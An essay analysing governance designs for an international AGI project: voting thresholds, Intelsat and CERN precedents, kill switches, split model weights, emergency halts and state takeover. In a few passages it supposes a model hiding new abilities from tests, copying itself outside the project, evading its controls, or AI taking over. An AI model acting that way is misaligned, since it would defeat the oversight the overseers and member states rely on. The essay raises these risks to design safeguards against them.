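The United States would hold two-thirds of the votes alone if 22 of the companies' 23 points were unsold, or only 12 if the 10 percent carries no votes. This could happen at the start, because the project would sell these shares in stages and presumably nobody can vote with an unsold share. Before any were sold, the United States would have 67.5 percent of the votes, or 77.6 percent if the 10 percent carries none, just as the project chose its developer and set the first limits on its models' values.

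If shares without votes do count towards the total, the result is almost the opposite. Suppose companies own the whole 23 percent and the 10 percent carries no votes. The nine founders together then have 67 votes out of 100 and need 66.7 to pass a major decision, so any founder with more than a third of a vote could block every one.

Under the explanation of the plan, two-thirds of the founders, six out of nine, must also agree to a major decision, which changes the result again. The United States would need five partners, and any four founders could block it. The four chip-supplying states could do so, but if one of them gave way, the United States could win with that state and the four English-speaking allies. Only the draft treaty would bind anyone, and its voting rule omits this condition.

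Another gap concerns training outside the project. The list of major decisions includes neither the limit of 10²⁷ calculations nor permission to exceed it, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to let an American company exceed 10²⁷ calculations in its own training run. The company would have to accept checks that it was not giving its model the ability to automate AI research. But enforcing the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any penalty if the company failed those checks.

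### How Intelsat limited its largest member

The original Intelsat had a simpler rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States could never make them alone, however the shares changed.

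For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay a decision that those three supported but could not block it permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. An AI project could similarly require every major decision to win at least half of the votes held by members other than the largest.

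Intelsat also shows that a dominant state can give up its majority on schedule. COMSAT, a private company the US government set up for the purpose, managed the satellites at first. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and transferred management to Intelsat itself by 1979.

However, in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans accepted poor terms because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to make such a trade. The 2026 sketch allows up to five years after AGI to agree permanent terms, and by then the partners may have very little to bargain with. A review after three years, as in the amendment clause for the seven-state project, would more likely come while the United States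 still needed the partners' chip-making machines.

### What the sketch leaves out

| Subject | What the sketch provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A broad aim, with definitions of safe, secure and beneficial AI | A closed list of activities |
| Leadership | A board of governors from countries with more than 1 percent of the investment | Terms of office, rules on dismissal, any protection for staff |
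| Money | Members invest and share the profits | A limit on retained surpluses or on borrowing |
| Inspection | Checks on members that train large models themselves | Outside audit or inspection of the project |
| Halting | Kill switches, outside the draft treaty | Who may use them, and who may restart a model |
| Amendment and expiry | Two-thirds of the votes, and a deadline for permanent terms | What happens if members miss the deadline |

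The 1 percent threshold for a seat on the board could exclude a founder. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent by the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 percent. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, would be close to the threshold.

The amended version tested below keeps the nine founders, the American 52 percent and the American half of the computers, because Forethought thinks the plan would not be politically feasible without them. It writes the kill switches and the divided weights into the treaty. It also adds the earlier clauses on the mandate, directors, money, inspection and halts. On matters those clauses cover, each founder gets one vote, whatever its share. Because the American half of the computers stays, the amended version has to drop the rule that no member may supply more than a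 third of the computing. For the original sketch, the tests assume that major decisions need six founders unless stated otherwise.

### The leading state takes the project over

Suppose a new model is far better than any earlier one at breaking into computer networks, and the American president wants it for the United States alone. The president sends officials to the American data centres and orders the American company that built the model to stop serving the partners, much as Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in 2026.

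If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, the draft treaty's voting rule would let it amend the treaty to give itself exclusive access. That would not count as capture, because the charter would allow it. If six founders had to agree to an amendment, the president would probably have to break the treaty openly, and the partners would depend on the physical safeguards.

Dividing the weights works well for a stored model. The project encrypts the weights and splits the key with a standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a random polynomial curve of degree five. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, but five points fit every possible key equally well.

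But a data centre has to unlock the weights to run the model, so a complete working copy would exist in the United States whenever the American half was in use. Some chips keep data encrypted even while computing on it, but they may not withstand officials who can take the machines apart.

The kill switches have a similar weakness, because officials on site could disconnect them. It is also unclear whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, and each of the nine leaders had a 2 percent chance per year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance of at least one bad shutdown would be about 17 percent a year. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown meant to restrain it.

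A better design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received new permission signed by enough founders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, mentions a related idea of letting a set number of key-holders together disable the hardware remotely. Forethought suspects that the United States would reject shared kill switches. Forethought suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own, but that would leave the American half running.

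The added clauses help mainly by giving the partners a fallback if the United States takes over the project. The second testing team would keep copies of the most important models outside the United States, and the partners would have half the computers. Washington would then face a rival with the same model instead of holding a monopoly, which might deter a president who had time to think. But no clause can stop officials from entering a building in their own country, and the United States would probably keep most of the engineers and could take over more chips from American companies. The two sides might then start the race that the project was meant to prevent.

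### The management becomes indispensable

Suppose that after six years, one company has built all the project's models and employs nearly everyone who understands them. Selling access to the models covers all the costs. The members dislike how the company is run and want to replace it.

They would at least own the models, so another company could legally take over. But choosing a developer is a major decision. If replacing one is too, it would require two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders, so four friendly founding governments, or the American government alone, could keep the company in place. Disagreement among the overseers would then protect the company, as it did the Port Authority. The company could improve its chances by opening large offices in four founding states. Bostrom notes that American defence companies spread their factories across politically important districts.

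The sketch would also let the managers accumulate money. Members are due a share of the profits, but no rule sets a deadline for paying it, so the managers could spend the money on the next training run. Without that money, the project would have to sell more shares, which would give its members a chance to ask questions. The developer could also buy shares, and although it would have no vote, it would gain a second financial reason to oppose halting a model.

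The finance clause closes most of these gaps, because it returns the surplus to the members and restricts borrowing. It doesn't cover contractors, though, so the amended version also needs a rule that a development contract ends after three years unless five founders vote to renew it. If the founders couldn't agree, the company would then lose the contract instead of keeping it. At least two companies should also share the work, even if this makes it slower and more expensive.

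Even with these rules, the members could not replace the management quickly. COMSAT's handover ended ten years after the talks on permanent terms began, and satellites changed more slowly than AI does. The second team could test a model and keep it running, but training the next one is much harder. If AI did most of the research by then, a new company would also have to rely on the models its predecessor had built.

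### A halt within hours

Suppose a model in training suddenly becomes much better at AI research on a Saturday night, and by Monday it might be able to evade its controls.

The original sketch does fairly well here. Halting a training run is not a major decision, so the United States could order it alone, and another founder might be able to use a kill switch. But the sketch provides no inspectors to tell the leaders what has happened. The members would have to agree on a responsible scaling policy, which might include warning levels, but its contents are undecided. The United States could also restart the model on Monday with its ordinary majority.

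Elsewhere in its series on an international project, Forethought proposes that the United States pause frontier AI development for a month once AI crosses defined thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. It is unsure whether enforcement and technical details would work. A month would be valuable for negotiation, but someone would still have to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, even outside working hours.

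In the amended version, the safety board can stop the model as soon as a test result passes a warning level. How quickly the board can act after the model changes depends mostly on the testing schedule. Suppose the testers start one test a day, each test takes four hours, and the board needs two hours to meet. A model that changed just after a test began could run for another 30 hours. If the testers started a test every two hours, each test took two hours, and an officer on duty could act within one hour, the longest delay would be five hours.

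More frequent testing also causes more false alarms. If the model is tested twelve times a day and each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is about 30 percent. The first alarm should therefore stop the model for perhaps twelve hours, and the full 21-day halt should follow only if a repeat test confirms the result.

One of the earlier clauses lets a simple majority of the members extend a halt beyond 21 days. In a project where votes follow shares, the United States would decide every extension alone, so the amended clause requires the agreement of five of the nine founders.

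These rules can't help if the model recognises the tests and hides its new ability, or if it has already copied itself to a computer outside the project. They also don't bind competitors. If China had a similar model a few weeks behind, the founders would be under great pressure to restart. Forethought wants the larger training runs partly because a bigger lead would give the project time to stop. Even so, the halt would last only as long as the founders believed they were still ahead.

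### A company with shareholders everywhere

Bostrom would prefer open global investment to a joint project. In this model, one or more companies build AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. The host state regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign owners to sell. Some of the data centres could be in other countries to make seizure harder.

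He argues that the law on property and companies is well established, whereas a new international body would be untested and slow to create. It would also struggle to keep secrets because its staff would come from many countries. Governments could also start immediately, because many AI companies and their suppliers already have foreign shareholders. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to oppose a seizure, and might make rivals a little less eager to race.

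Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control, however. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrations and that voting power should ideally be spread widely. But with those numbers, someone who owned 0.2 percent of the company in 1,000-vote shares would have two-thirds of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares.

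A takeover by the leading state would be at least as easy as under the Forethought sketch. The host government could still block products and restrict exports, and even a foreign investor who kept every share might lose access to the models. Bostrom accepts that huge profits and military importance would make the company a tempting political target. The promise not to seize the company has the same weakness as a promise of low inflation, because the government would be most tempted to break it once the company had succeeded.

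The management could, by design, fund itself. Shareholders with enough votes could dismiss it, and if several companies competed, none would be indispensable. In the single-company version, governments would help the company stay far ahead, so competition would no longer provide that protection.

A company has an advantage when a project must halt suddenly, because one executive can give the order. But that executive would have a strong financial reason to wait for more evidence. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow and suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials working inside the company. Either arrangement might produce a fast decision, but that would depend heavily on the people involved.

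### More members, or no joint laboratory

CERN gives each member state one vote, a rule that in an AI project would deny the United States the majority it has under the Forethought sketch. CERN's convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. The ban on military work would suit an AI project, but publishing everything would make dangerous models easier to copy. The United States is not a member of CERN, and an AI project it didn't join would have to compete with American AI companies.

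*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes that "bridge powers" pool their computers and research, and bet on approaches that don't require matching the largest developers' scale. It also argues that there is a market for unusually reliable AI. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier, and that sovereignty requires competing using methods already known to work.

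The gap in funding supports his doubts. Forethought's sketch cites a trend that would take the cost of the largest training run to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, whereas the European laboratory starts with a little over €1 billion. The laboratory would struggle to gain a technical monopoly, so escape is a smaller danger. But halting its models would not stop the most capable ones elsewhere.

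A body with more members would represent more people. Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, describes an idealised scenario with a single AGI under an agency supported by the United Nations, the engineers' association IEEE, governments and companies. He wants democratic oversight and a transparent system instead of one unified AI agent, but acknowledges the risk of centralised power. Broad membership would make it harder for one state to capture the body with its votes, but no harder for a host state to seize a data centre. The management would also be harder to replace if dozens of governments had to agree.

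Recent diplomacy has made a broad project less likely. In August 2026, ChinaTechNews.com's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) described a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they could not join the US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. This policy runs counter to Forethought's sketch, which invites China to become a member and rewards countries that stay outside but keep to the limits. By contrast, OpenAI supports a US-led governance body that China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

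Britain wants common safeguards instead of a joint laboratory. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Enikos' Greek news report *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) cites Politico's view that American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable are obstacles.

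The compact would not settle who owns an AI laboratory or who can dismiss its managers. But its standards for inspection and incident reports could apply to private companies now and to a joint project later. The compact could also make a halt easier to sustain if competitors outside the project accepted the same limits.

### Can a treaty bind whoever controls the most capable AI?

Any of these designs could fail if one government controls an AI that can break into its partners' networks, defeat their weapons and do the work of millions of engineers. The partners can outvote that government, sue it or stop selling it chips, but that may no longer be enough to make it comply. Forethought lists as an unsolved problem whether commitments would be enforceable at all against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

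The seriousness of the objection depends on what AGI turns out to do. The possibilities in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) include a slow case, in which bottlenecks slow everything down and competitors soon catch up, and a case in which AI itself takes over. In the slow case, no member becomes strong enough to ignore the others for long. If AI takes over, a charter matters only for what it did beforehand to prevent that. The objection is strongest between these extremes, where people keep control of the AI but one government pulls far ahead.

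The best reply is that no government has such an advantage when the treaty takes effect, and the treaty can influence whether one ever gets it. It can determine where the computers are, who has copies of the models and how many governments must agree before a model runs. Inspectors could also test whether a model would obey a secret order from one government. Forethought's draft would require limits on the models' values to prevent loyalty to any single country or person. If those limits worked, the model might refuse to help a president who seized the data centres.

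The reply is weakest where it relies on people to obey the rules. An American takeover today would need thousands of engineers, officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them would refuse or warn the partners. A government whose AI did most of these people's work would need far fewer of them. Testing the model's loyalty is also an uncertain safeguard, since a hidden instruction may be hard to find and a government with the unlocked weights could retrain the model.

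Vote thresholds alone would therefore do little against a determined takeover, although they could prevent a lawful one. The partners' strongest protection is to keep something the leading state still needs. The United States now needs chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, but Forethought points out that it would depend on its allies less if it developed its own industry or already owned enough chips to build AGI. The partners could make new deliveries in yearly stages, starting only once their half of the computers was running and an unannounced test had shown they could stop the American half.
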